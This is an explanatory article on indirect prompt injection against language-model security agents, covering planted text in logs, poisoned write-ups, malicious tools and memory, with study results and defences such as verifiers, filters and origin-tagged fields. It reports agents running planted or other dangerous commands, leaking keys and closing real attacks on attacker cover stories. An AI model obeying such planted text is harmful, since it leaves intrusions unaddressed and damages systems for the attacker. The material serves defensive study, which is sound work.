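# Attacks on language-model security agents through logs, playbooks, tool descriptions and retrieval, and the verifiers that keep their policy intact

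## What a security agent does and where its policy is enforced

A security agent is a language-model system that reads an organisation's security data and proposes or takes defensive actions, such as cutting an infected laptop off from the network. The organisation sets rules for which actions the agent may propose, in what order, and who has to approve them. But the agent also reads a lot of text written by outsiders, some of it by the attackers it is meant to catch. That text can lead the agent to propose something the rules forbid or leave out something they require. The main safeguard is a verifier, a component that passes, changes or refuses each proposal before it can take effect. The point where it does so is called the policy boundary.

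### Inside a security operations centre

Security agents mostly work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of intrusion. *To SOC or not to SOC* (David S, 2023), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the usual arrangement. Logs go into a SIEM (security information and event management) tool, which correlates them, applies rules and produces alerts. Analysts then triage the alerts, deciding which are real and which can wait. The logs can come from servers, firewalls, web applications, antivirus software and industrial control systems, according to *Build an SOC*, a guide from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NL). The logs, alerts and network records are together called telemetry.

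When an alert turns out to be real, analysts follow a playbook (some teams call it a runbook), a written procedure for handling that type of incident. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software can carry out parts of a playbook without waiting for a person. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) lists system quarantine, traffic blocking and credential revocation among the actions SOAR can automate. It also warns that a badly configured platform may mistake ordinary user behaviour for an incident, isolate the machines involved and disrupt the service they provide. That risk exists even when all the steps are fixed in advance, and with a language model, not all of them are.

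### What the language model adds

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An agent runs the model in a loop. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a survey of 100 peer-reviewed papers, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe how the agent observes the current state (such as an alert), selects an action, executes it, and reasons over the result to decide what to do next. The agent may repeat this cycle many times before it produces an answer.

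The context is the text given to the model at any one step. It holds the operator's instructions, the alert and the results of earlier steps, and the model has no other information about the incident. Tools are functions that the surrounding software runs at the model's request, such as a log search or a change to a firewall. The model only writes the request, which names the tool and fills in the details. Ordinary code then carries it out, so a check can be placed between the request and its effect. The model can identify the available tools from their tool descriptions, short texts in the context that explain what each tool does and how to call it.

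Retrieval means fetching documents or stored notes into the context when they are needed, typically by searching a collection for passages similar to the current case. An agent uses retrieval to find the right playbook among hundreds. Memory consists of notes kept from earlier steps or cases, and the agent usually retrieves long-term notes the same way.

Vendors already sell agents of this kind. Microsoft documents one that starts automatically whenever a supported alert appears, resolves the alerts it classifies as false alarms, and leaves the others open for an analyst. Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* describes agents that gather evidence and reason about alerts, paired with fixed playbooks so that analysts keep control of high-impact actions. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* pointed out that Google's announcement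 gave no detailed criteria for when a containment step needs human approval. CrowdStrike lets customers set each workflow anywhere from human approval to fully autonomous execution.

In a survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security products, 14% of security professionals said that AI in their SOC could take some remediation actions alone, 70% said it could act with human approval, and 13% said it only made recommendations. Executives were more likely than security architects to report high autonomy (18% against 9%). Many SOCs also use AI informally. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), which summarizes a long-running SANS Institute poll, reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools, while 36% have built them into a defined workflow. The poll drew 444 responses from practitioners.

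The typical agent today proposes actions for a person to approve, though a minority of agents act alone. Nie and colleagues conclude from the 100 papers they reviewed that researchers have taught agents to act but have not yet set firm limits on what they may do or made their actions auditable.

### Why instructions and data look alike

The model receives everything in its context as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. That sequence includes the operator's rules and can also include log lines caused by an intruder.

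Older computer systems had a similar problem and found ways to contain it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and several other institutions, gives two examples. A processor can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to run anything in it as code. A database can accept a query with blanks and receive the values for them separately, so that it treats those values as data even if they contain query language. Language models have no equivalent. Developers put labels around outside text and instruct the model to treat the text inside as data. But the labels are also tokens, and the model has only learned in training to follow them; no separate mechanism enforces them. Persistent attackers have kept getting past such labels, and the paper conjectures that they always will. *Prompt Injection Remains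 Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), similarly told a London security conference that there is no reliable way to enforce privilege boundaries between the system prompt, the user's question and the content an agent retrieves.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that training and other defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks. But a strict ban on following instructions found in data would break many agents, because their job includes finding and following instructions. Security agents are an awkward case because they should follow the steps in a playbook they have just retrieved but ignore anything resembling a step in a log they retrieved a moment earlier.

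Prompt injection is any attack that exploits this mixing. In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the operator places instructions in content that the agent reads while working. The indirect form matters most for a SOC, since the people typing to the agent are the organisation's own analysts. It is also unusually easy to deliver there. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) observe in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that an attacker targeting ordinary document-reading assistants has to get the text into something a user will later open, whereas a SOC records attack traffic by design.

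Text can also mislead an agent without instructing it to do anything. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) studies security write-ups that contain false technical claims but no commands to the model. A filter that looks for instructions in data would find none in these write-ups.

### A retailer's agent

An invented online retailer has a security agent that handles alerts about its servers. The agent can search logs and retrieve playbooks freely. When it classifies an alert as needing a response, it writes a plan from a short list of actions: collect evidence from a host (any computer on the network), isolate the host, block an outside address, or restore the host from a clean backup. An analyst reads the plan, and the response platform carries out the actions the analyst accepts. The retailer has three rules.

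1. If telemetry shows an outsider running commands on a host, the plan must include isolating that host.
2. Evidence collection has to come before restoring, because restoring wipes the disk and the intruder's traces with it.
3. Restoring needs written approval from the duty manager, on file in the ticket system.

The third rule makes restoring an approval-gated action, which means the policy allows it only with recorded approval from an authorised person. Isolating and blocking need no approval at the retailer, but real organisations can be stricter. The catalogue and the three types of rule follow *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026), which studied response plans for 200 real incidents at a financial-sector SOC where isolation needed approval too.

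Suppose an alert comes in that one of the shop's web servers has opened a connection to an unfamiliar address and someone is typing commands over it. A good plan is to isolate the server, collect evidence, block the address and ask the duty manager for permission to restore the server.

Attacks can spoil that plan in two ways. The first is to get a forbidden action through. The agent proposes restoring the server immediately, and the analyst, who also wants the shop back online, sees nothing wrong with that. The restore then wipes the disk before anyone has copied it. Barbieri and colleagues illustrate their verifier with almost the same case. The plan contains only a restore, so the verifier adds evidence collection, and it removes the restore because no approval is on file.

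The other failure is omission, in which an attacker gets the agent not to take or recommend an action that the policy requires. Pandey and Bhujang list the results an intruder would like: a malicious event labelled benign, a summary that leaves out or plays down the attack, or a recommendation to do nothing. The agent can produce any of these without calling a tool. In a design like the one Microsoft documents, a wrong "false alarm" verdict resolves the alert. The agent has permission to resolve false alarms, so the record of its actions looks normal, and the alert is no longer among the open cases that an analyst would pick up.

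Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the attacker achieved their aim. It helps to check which of the two failures a rate counts, because a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

Some harmful proposals break no rule. If planted text leads the retailer's agent to propose blocking the address of the company that processes the shop's card payments, the proposal satisfies all three rules, but once it is carried out the shop can no longer take card payments. A verifier checks proposals only against its policy, so it would reject this one only if someone had written a rule that covers payment processors.

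### Where the policy can sit

The easiest way to apply the retailer's rules is to write them into the agent's prompt and rely on the model to follow them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, calls instructions alone a weak defence, and they can increase rule-breaking even without an attacker. When Barbieri and colleagues gave the same policy text to two models, both since superseded, the rate of rule-breaking actions rose sharply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell slightly for GPT-5.2. The changes were 1.12 and about 0.14 respectively on Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions on which statisticians conventionally count 0.8 as large.

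A second option is to check the proposed plan. A verifier reviews the agent's list of actions before the analyst sees it. Barbieri and colleagues argue for checking at this stage because an analyst reads and approves the plan before any tool runs, which makes the plan the first place where a bad recommendation can do damage. Because the verifier has the whole sequence, it can also detect that restoration comes before evidence collection or that isolation is missing.

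The remaining option is to check each tool call as the agent makes it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes this approach from operating systems, where a reference monitor checks every request against a policy and permits or rejects it. No request may bypass the monitor, a requirement called complete mediation. An agent needs this kind of check if no person reads its plan before it acts, or if it keeps reading new material after an analyst approves the plan, since that material may lead it to depart from the plan.

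A monitor that checks tool calls one at a time can enforce their order only if it keeps a history, and it has nothing to intercept when the agent makes no call. At the retailer, such a monitor can block an unapproved restore but will not, by itself, detect that nobody isolated the server. Detecting that omission requires checking the plan or monitoring the alerts independently of the agent.

The choice of commands on the allow-list also matters. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it ran one harmless-looking network command without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a case in which instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to send out secret keys through that command. Fogel reported attacks that an allow-list made easier, because the commands the agent needed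 were already approved.

### How far the attacker's text can reach

When a security agent's policy is written in its prompt, an attacker can interfere with it directly by planting text that the agent reads. The model processes the rules and the planted text in the same sequence, and when they conflict, it may follow either.

A deterministic verifier applies fixed rules in ordinary code and gives the same answer to the same input. If one checks the plan or the tool call, an attacker cannot persuade it to break the policy, because it does not interpret prose. The attacker can still influence what it checks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that hostile data can poison an agent's work through the arguments of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instruction, so the verifier may receive a correct action that targets the wrong machine.

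The attacker may also tamper with the information a rule depends on. The retailer's third rule depends on whether an approval exists. If the verifier checks the ticket system itself, the attacker needs the duty manager's account, or something close to it, to forge an approval. If the verifier accepts the agent's statement that approval was given, a planted sentence might be enough. The first rule depends on telemetry, so the verifier should read the event records rather than the agent's summary of them. Even then, an intrusion recorded in an unexpected form will not trigger the rule.

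A model-based verifier is a second language model that judges the proposal against the policy. It can interpret requirements that nobody managed to write as code, but unlike fixed rules, it can be manipulated through the text it reads, just as the agent can. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to using a model as the reference monitor for this reason, and because there is no precise specification for proving that the model enforces the policy. OpenAI's guide says a reviewing model can flag ambiguous cases and recommend escalation, but such advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. The guide also recommends placing limits as close as possible to the effects they limit. For the retailer, this would mean that the backup system itself refuses a restore without an approval on file.

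### Who can write to what the agent reads

A reviewer of a security agent can start by listing its inputs and asking, for each, who is able to put text there.

| Input channel | Who can write to it | Access that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Anyone whose traffic or login attempts the organisation records | A connection to a public-facing service; no account |
| Playbooks | Staff who maintain internal procedures; any author of a public write-up | Editing rights for internal ones; somewhere to publish for public ones |
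| Tool descriptions | Whoever develops or runs the tool | Control of a tool the organisation has connected, or will agree to connect |
| Retrieved entries | Anyone who can add to a collection the agent searches, such as a wiki, old tickets or web pages | From none, for public pages, to a staff account |
| Memory | Analysts who give feedback; the agent itself, from what it reads | Feedback rights, or none if outside text can end up in a saved note |

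Telemetry is the easiest channel for an attacker to use. Pandey and Bhujang assume a remote attacker with no credentials, no internal access and no way to alter logs after the SIEM has ingested them. The attacker still chooses the URLs requested, the user-agent string, the request body, the domain names looked up and the usernames tried at a login page, all of which can end up in a log. Planting a public write-up takes a little more effort. Each one in the *Poisoned Playbooks* study took roughly 30 to 60 minutes to write, and a single one could influence any agent that retrieved it.

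Tool descriptions usually come from a supplier, which can change them. OpenAI treats tools, connectors and skills (packaged instructions for a type of task) as a supply chain, and warns that a connector that only reads data today may be able to change it after an update. It advises keeping newly exposed actions blocked until their owner has reviewed them. Tracing an instruction to its source is harder for an agent than for a web browser, which mostly loads scripts from explicit addresses.

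The safety of an agent's memory depends on how carefully the operator controls what is written to it. In Microsoft's triage agent, an analyst's comment on an email verdict becomes a stored lesson only after the analyst chooses to teach the agent, previews the lesson and saves it. The analyst needs at least the same permissions as the agent to do this, and a security administrator can reject the feedback later. ChatGPT's Mac app once had much looser controls. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an attack in which text in an untrusted document or website inserted instructions into the app's saved memories, which made the app send the user's later conversations to a server the attacker controlled.

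## Instructions hidden in logs and alerts

A SOC is designed to record attack traffic, so an attacker can deliver text to a security agent just by sending a request. A suspicious-looking request may also raise an alert that leads the agent to the log entry. Pandey and Bhujang point out that a single request can carry both the break-in attempt and the text meant to disguise it. They call this log-substrate prompt injection, while Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, call it passive prompt injection.

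Cloud systems are just as open to injected text. Application error messages typically include the input that caused the failure, and Shah (2026) notes in *LogJack* that this lets any ordinary user get text into the logs. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) describe the same exposure for cloud storage in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, where the provider records file names and user-agent strings exactly as the client sent them. They think providers are right to do this because investigators need a faithful record.

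An attacker can fit long instructions into a log. OpenClaw is an AI assistant that connects to email, cloud platforms and local machines. Kerkhofs (2026), in *Log poisoning in AI agents*, reports that OpenClaw copied two request headers into its logs without cleaning them, and that the headers could carry nearly 15 KB, or several pages of text.

Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, lists what an attacker can gain this way: suppressed detections, investigations of decoys, an agent that can't reach any conclusion, and tool calls of the attacker's choosing. Pandey and Bhujang measured the suppression of detections, and Shah measured the attacker-chosen tool calls.

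### Verdicts, summaries and advice

Pandey and Bhujang tested an analyst assistant that had no tools. They gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, synthetic log entries showing attacks such as password guessing and SQL injection (inserting commands into a database query). The model had to give a verdict on each entry, a summary, or advice on how to respond.

They planted four kinds of text. Some entries contained plain commands to disregard earlier instructions. Others falsely claimed the authority of senior security staff, imitated the structure of the log or an analyst's notes, or looked like encoded data. They also compared four levels of defence:

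- no defence at all;
- labelled fields, with a warning in the prompt that their values are untrusted data;
- labelled fields plus a scrubber that replaces suspicious phrases;
- labelled fields plus a fixed list of permitted answers.

That makes 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious entries and 80 harmless ones. An attack on a verdict succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign. An attack on a summary succeeded if the summary followed the planted text, left out the attack or wrongly ended on a benign judgment. For advice, success meant a recommendation to do nothing or not to escalate. Converted from the published rates, these are the successes out of 120:

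| Output | Planted text | No defence | Labelled fields | Labels and scrubber | Labels and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Plain commands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdict | False authority | 82 | 18 | 26 | 40 |
| Verdict | Imitated structure | 20 | 20 | 26 | 19 |
| Summary | Plain commands | 8 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Summary | False authority | 59 | 53 | 42 | 29 |
| Summary | Imitated structure | 115 | 90 | 32 | 46 |
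| Advice | Plain commands | 11 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Advice | False authority | 41 | 13 | 25 | 24 |
| Advice | Imitated structure | 47 | 44 | 10 | 12 |

Text that looked like encoded data never worked. Plain commands, the best-known form of prompt injection, changed no verdicts, although they spoiled a few summaries and recommendations. False authority was far more effective, getting 68% of malicious entries past the undefended model, 15% past the model with labelled fields and 33% past the model with fixed answers. Pandey and Bhujang put the margin of error at 7 to 9 percentage points, so the difference between 18 and 26 wrong verdicts may be chance, but the difference between 18 and 40 is too large to be.

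Fixed answers prevent the attacker's wording from reaching an analyst, but the restriction applies only after the model has read the entry. By then, a false claim of authority may already have changed how the model weighs the evidence. Code that checks the form of the output has no reason to reject "benign", because it is a permitted answer. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the error rate is higher because the claimed authority tips more cases towards benign when the model has so few answers to choose from, but they did not test this separately.

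The retailer's short list of permitted actions has the same weakness. If planted text convinces the agent that the web server alert needs no response, the agent writes no plan, and a verifier that only checks plans never runs.

Summaries were the weakest point. Imitated structure spoiled 96% of them without defences and 38% with fixed answers. The spoiled summaries in the undefended condition left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. None contained an explicit benign verdict, so a monitor looking for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of them. A model can go wrong in more ways when writing a summary than when giving a verdict, because it has to choose which evidence to mention and how to express doubt.

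Pandey and Bhujang report that average attack success fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. Those averages include the plain commands and the encoded-looking text, both of which hardly worked under any condition. Success with the other two kinds of text fell from about 50% to about 24%.

These numbers come from one older model and synthetic logs, and such results date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst calibrated on earlier research. It predicted that plain commands would suppress 92% of malicious entries in the undefended condition, but they suppressed none when tested on the real model.

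### Agents that can run commands

A wrong summary causes harm only if it misleads a person. Shah tested cloud debugging agents, which had tools for running commands and so could act directly on what they read. These agents investigate faults rather than intrusions, but they read logs similar to those that security agents read.

Shah placed 32 poisoned records among realistic logs, error reports and build output in a real Amazon cloud account, and tested each one five times on each of eight models, for 160 trials per model. The planted text typically looked like a routine repair instruction. In the main condition, the prompt told the agent that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The test software intercepted each command before it could take effect. As a baseline, Shah also ran ten harmless records five times each.

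| Model | Planted command run | Any dangerous command run | Injection noticed | Dangerous command run on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
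| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

Noticing an injection did not reliably make an agent safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed it in 115 of 160 trials and never ran the planted command, though the true rate of running it could still be as high as 2.3%. In 31 trials, however, it ran a different dangerous command of its own. It ran no dangerous commands on the harmless logs, which suggests that the poisoned text influenced it. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a planted command as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data, but ran the rest of the command, which would have changed a production setting.

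Even on harmless logs, Llama 3.3 ran dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 9 of 50, about the same rate as on poisoned logs. Some of the harmless records were reports of incidents that staff had already resolved, included to test whether a model would repeat the old repair steps. Someone who tested only poisoned logs would attribute all such commands to the attacker.

Shah identified dangerous commands using unvalidated text patterns, so the figures for "any dangerous command" are rougher than those for the planted command, which had to match word for word. They may also be too low, because each trial ended at the first dangerous command.

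The agents ran the planted command much less often when Shah told them to report their findings and not carry out any fixes. Seven of the eight models ran it in fewer than 2% of trials, though Llama 3.3 still did so in 30%. No model ran a dangerous command on harmless logs. Shah recommends removing tools that an agent does not need and requiring human approval for any command that changes infrastructure. The retailer's agent already works this way, so a planted command can at worst add a bad action to its plan, which the verifier and the analyst have a chance to stop.

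### False explanations

Planted text can mislead an agent without containing a command. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked IT-operations agents, which diagnose software faults and propose or carry out repairs. Their planted text gave a false but plausible cause for an error, along with a repair that would weaken the system, such as reverting to a software version with known security holes. The attacker had no account and no inside knowledge of the target.

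The experiment covered 180 trials across three test applications, two agent designs and two OpenAI models. In 90% of the trials, the agent proposed or carried out the attacker's repair. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1. Of the three applications, a hotel-booking one had the lowest rate, 82%, because it recorded outside text only as web addresses, and their encoding garbled the message. Another language model judged whether each repair matched the attacker's aim, and a manual check of 20 trials found no errors. The attack also worked in 11 of 15 trials where the agent was doing a routine inspection and no alert had gone off.

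Pasquini and colleagues then kept the harmful repairs but replaced the false explanations with ten standard prompt-injection phrases. They tested these on the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack, and all ten failed. In more than half of the trials, the agent identified the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures.

False explanations are also hard for a human reviewer to catch. In one example, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and added it to the attacker's diagnosis. This accurate detail, which the attacker had not supplied, made the false diagnosis look well researched. An analyst at the retailer who checked only the facts in a plan might find many of them correct.

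Pasquini and colleagues expect their technique to also work in security operations centres, but they did not test it there. The write-ups in *Poisoned Playbooks* rely on false technical guidance too.

### Cover stories and a late-2026 model

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company of 200 people, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure, and hid 26 types of attack among normal activity. Detectors raised alerts, and a language model decided which to close. Canale ran this in November 2026 with Google's Gemini 4, set to low reasoning effort, and with the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite. The prompt told both models to treat every field as untrusted data.

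Both models cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about 3, but they made serious mistakes even before anyone planted any text. Of 39 attacks the detectors had found, Gemini 4 left 12 without an open alert and flash-lite left 17, so an analyst would no longer have found those attacks in the queue.

Ready-made instructions in the log fields added little to this. They caused flash-lite to close one further case and Gemini 4 none. Cover stories worked better. Canale had another model write innocent explanations for the activity, such as approved maintenance, into fields that an attacker would control. If the explanation failed, the attacking model saw the verdict and tried again. Among the attacks that each model had not already closed by mistake, the cover stories had these results:

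- Flash-lite closed 6 of 27 on the first attempt and 15 of 27 within eight attempts.
- Gemini 4 closed 4 of 24 on the first attempt, and no more within four attempts.

The later attempts used the agent's verdicts on earlier ones, which few outsiders would see. The first attempts needed no feedback, and about one in six still succeeded against Gemini 4.

Canale points out that telling the model to treat log fields as data does not address this problem, because a cover story is data. It is a claim about the world that would sometimes be true in a real company. The retailer's agent cannot tell from the log entry whether someone approved the maintenance, so it would have to look for the approval in the ticket system.

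Canale reduced the losses by limiting in advance which alerts the model could close. Ordinary code combines the detectors' signals into a risk score. Alerts scoring 0.9 or more bypass the model and go to analysts, as do certain rare and severe signals. The model can close other alerts only if it reports at least 0.9 confidence that they are benign.

Canale also improved the detection stage that feeds the model. In three two-day simulations, the full system detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's decision. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, and there were about 6 false alarms a day. In three new simulations, it lost 4 of 23. When Canale tried adaptive cover stories on seven attacks, Gemini 4 closed an alert for two of them, but both had another alert that stayed open.

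Seven attacks is a small sample, and the protection depends on the risk score. An attack that triggers only weak signals gets a low score, and whether it succeeds then depends on the model's judgment.

### Input filters

Another common defence is an input filter, a separate classifier that scans text for injected instructions before the agent reads it. Shah ran the 32 poisoned records through several commercial and open-source filters:

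- Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 1, the most obvious one.
- Google's Model Armor caught none.
- An open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught 1 and also flagged a harmless record.
- Amazon's Bedrock filter did not inspect the results of tool calls, so it never examined the logs.

The filters did detect the same planted text when Shah submitted it without the surrounding log format. According to Shah, timestamps, service names and error traces make the text look like ordinary operations material, whereas developers train these classifiers on blunt commands.

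Pasquini and colleagues got similar results with false explanations. Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of them, and DataSentinel, a research system trained against adaptive attackers, caught 15%. None of the three flagged clean text.

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues got a far better result in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026). Their filter is itself a language model, and its prompt explains the difference between a log entry that describes an attack and one that contains instructions. It caught 189 of 200 hostile inputs and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. The same model without the filter software caught only 50 of the hostile inputs. At least some of the weakness Shah found therefore seems fixable by explaining logs in the filter's prompt.

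However, Koutidis and colleagues took 150 of the 200 test inputs from public collections of jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to produce harmful content, and placed them inside log entries. The other 50 were disguised versions, for example with look-alike letters. Requests for harmful content are easier to spot in a server log than false maintenance notes. The 94.5% catch rate is therefore weak evidence about the cover stories and false explanations that worked best in other studies.

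The filter was also slow. The median request took about 14 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the model alone, because each accepted input needed three model calls in a row. Koutidis and colleagues consider this acceptable when a person reviews the response anyway, but too slow for decisions such as whether to let someone log in. Putting a smaller model in front to handle easy cases brought the median down to 0.18 seconds, but the catch rate fell to 58%.

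When this filter rejects an input, the main model never receives it, so an attacker can prevent the analysis of an alert about a real intrusion by including text that triggers the filter. A security agent's filter therefore needs to pass blocked alerts to a person.

### Separating fields by origin

Establishing who wrote a piece of text is easier than filtering it by meaning. In a typical web server log, the server supplies the time and the error code, and the visitor supplies the requested address and the user-agent string.

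Pasquini and colleagues built a defence called AIOpsShield on this distinction. Before the agent goes into service, the defenders send a unique marker through every input they can find in their own application, then search the telemetry for it. Outsiders can write text into any entry where the marker appears. For each of these entries, a language model drafts a pattern that picks out the outsider's text, and ordinary code checks that the pattern works. Attackers cannot influence this stage, because the telemetry it uses contains no text from outside users. The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 patterns.

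Before the agent reads a log entry, ordinary code replaces each value supplied by an outsider with a placeholder. The same value always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see, for example, that fifty failed logins came from the same user. The original logs stay intact for human investigators.

When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with this defence in place, none succeeded. The agent did almost as well in ordinary work, completing 17 of 36 fault-finding runs with the defence and 18 without it. The defence's main weakness is incomplete coverage, because defenders may overlook an input and some entries have too little structure for a pattern to match. It also does nothing against attacks through other channels, such as a malicious tool.

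The problem is harder in security work because what a user typed is often the main evidence of an intrusion, while it rarely matters for finding a software fault. An SQL injection attempt, for example, may be visible only in the text of the request. If a placeholder replaced that text, the retailer's agent would be safe from planted text but unable to recognise the attack.

Manivannan and Alharthi keep the outsider's text but restrict its use. Their agent investigates access to a decoy storage bucket, which no legitimate user has reason to touch. The agent uses nine fields from each log event. Seven come from the cloud provider: the time, source address, access key, account identity, bucket, operation and error code. The other two, the stored object's name and the user-agent string, come from the client.

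The system groups events into incidents using only the address, key, identity and bucket, so an attacker cannot split an incident or merge it with another through the text they write. An attacker can still split an incident by pausing, because the system closes it after 15 minutes without activity. In one of ten test scenarios, a 20-minute gap turned a single attack into two apparently unrelated incidents.

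Manivannan and Alharthi also specify that code should shorten the text in the client's two fields, neutralise special characters and place the result in a marked region of the prompt that the model must treat as data. Code that compares events should use a hash (a fingerprint computed from the text) instead of the text itself. They have not built these parts or tested the system against planted instructions. The marked region would probably not be enough alone. It closely resembles the labelled fields in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, which still let through 18 false verdicts and 90 spoiled summaries out of 120.

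Manivannan and Alharthi also insist that the final report should include planted text, because hiding it would suppress evidence. A request that contains instructions for an AI analyst is a strong sign of an attack.

Pandey and Bhujang would require the model to cite the fields that support any benign verdict. If each field were also labeled with its origin, ordinary code could reject a benign verdict that relied only on text the client supplied. At the retailer, this check would reject the agent's verdict if it dismissed the web server alert only because the intruder's own request described the activity as approved maintenance.

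## Poisoned playbooks and security write-ups

A security agent reads logs, its organisation's playbooks, and public write-ups that explain how a vulnerability works and which systems it affects. An attacker can publish a write-up containing a false technical claim and wait for agents to retrieve it.

A poisoned playbook might falsely state that a certain web framework checks every request before the vulnerable code runs. An agent that believes the claim will close the alert by its own reasoning, without an injected instruction telling it to. As with the cover stories in logs, telling the agent to treat the text as data doesn't help. The agent also can't distrust all write-ups, since it looks them up to learn things it doesn't know.

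### How the study worked

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam built an agent that could search 8,651 security write-ups by keyword and by meaning. They gave it 11 hacking exercises, each with a planted flaw to find and exploit, and wrote false documents to mislead it. The attacker in this scenario can publish documents but has no access to the model, the search system or the victim's session.

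The exercises came from Dreamhack, a Korean training site, and most of the material about them is in Korean, so few English-language documents competed with the false ones. Park and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the false document is the agent's only source on the point, an "information monopoly".

They measured the poison adoption rate, a version of the attack success rate. An attempt counts as adoption if the agent's strategy depends on a claim that appears only in the false document. They tested Claude Opus 4 and the newer Opus 4.6, and repeated some tests on GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. All four models are now out of date.

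In the first set of tests, the agent received the false document directly, together with the exercise's own files. Both Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 rejected some of the false claims, only Opus 4 adopted some others, and both models adopted the rest. In a comparison across model families under an information monopoly, GPT-5.3 and Gemini adopted the false claim in all nine exercises, and Claude did so in all five for which the paper reports its result.

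The false claims led the agent to dismiss a real vulnerability in four of those nine exercises, pursue a fruitless target in three, and use a flawed method on the right vulnerability in two. The four dismissals matter most to a defender, because a security agent that makes the same mistake will leave a real vulnerability unaddressed.

In the second set of tests, Park and colleagues put the false documents into a copy of the collection, removed correct write-ups where necessary, and let the agent search and use its tools as normal. The false document often ranked at or near the top of the results. When the attack failed, the agent had usually read the document and rejected it. For example, all three model families had adopted a false claim about the SQLite database when given it directly, but the agent rejected it in the full test after finding code in the exercise that contradicted it. The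 agent still adopted a false claim about how a system library reads network addresses, because nothing in the exercise files covered that.

### Eleven real vulnerabilities

Park and colleagues then tested Opus 4.6 on 11 real vulnerabilities. The false claims described protections, such as an input check or a sandbox, that supposedly blocked the attacker.

| Vulnerabilities | False claims adopted |
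|---|---|
| Well documented: Jenkins, Log4Shell, Spring4Shell | 0 of 3 |
| Newer than the model's training data, with a claim about runtime behaviour: React, SharePoint, n8n, Oracle E-Business Suite, Windows Server Update Services, OpenSSL, Apache Tika | 7 of 7 |
| Newer than the model's training data, but in an area the model knew well: Redis | 0 of 1 |

Runtime behaviour is what software does when it runs. It can depend on the software's exact version, its settings and the components around it, so an agent cannot always work it out from a description of the vulnerability.

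An earlier model had adopted the false claim about Redis. Opus 4.6 rejected it and cited specific knowledge of how Redis isolates scripts.

The cases differed mainly in how much the model already knew. The false claims were fairly similar, and severity doesn't explain the pattern, because nearly all the vulnerabilities score between 9.8 and 10 on the standard ten-point scale. But there are only 11 cases, and the paper reports each one as 0% or 100% without stating how many runs that figure is based on.

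### The Verification Boundary

Park and colleagues explain these results by what the agent could use to refute a claim. Their classification, the Verification Boundary, sorts the claims an agent reads, not the actions it proposes, and is unrelated to the verifier at the policy boundary.

Let *c* be a claim, *S* the material the agent can inspect (such as source code and configuration files), and *K* what the model knows from training. The level of the claim is then

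$$
L(c; S, K) = \begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } \mathrm{verifiable}(c, S) \\
2 & \text{if } \neg\,\mathrm{verifiable}(c, S) \land \mathrm{assessable}(c, K) \\
3 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

A claim is "verifiable" here if the material is enough to confirm or refute it, and "assessable" if the model has enough information to judge reliably whether it is plausible.

Suppose the retailer's shop uses a software library to resize product photos, and someone reports a flaw in the library. The security agent can read the shop's code and configuration. It retrieves a write-up that gives a false reason to believe the shop is safe.

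- **Level 1, code-verifiable.** The write-up states that the shop's configuration turns photo resizing off. The agent opens the configuration file and sees that resizing is on.
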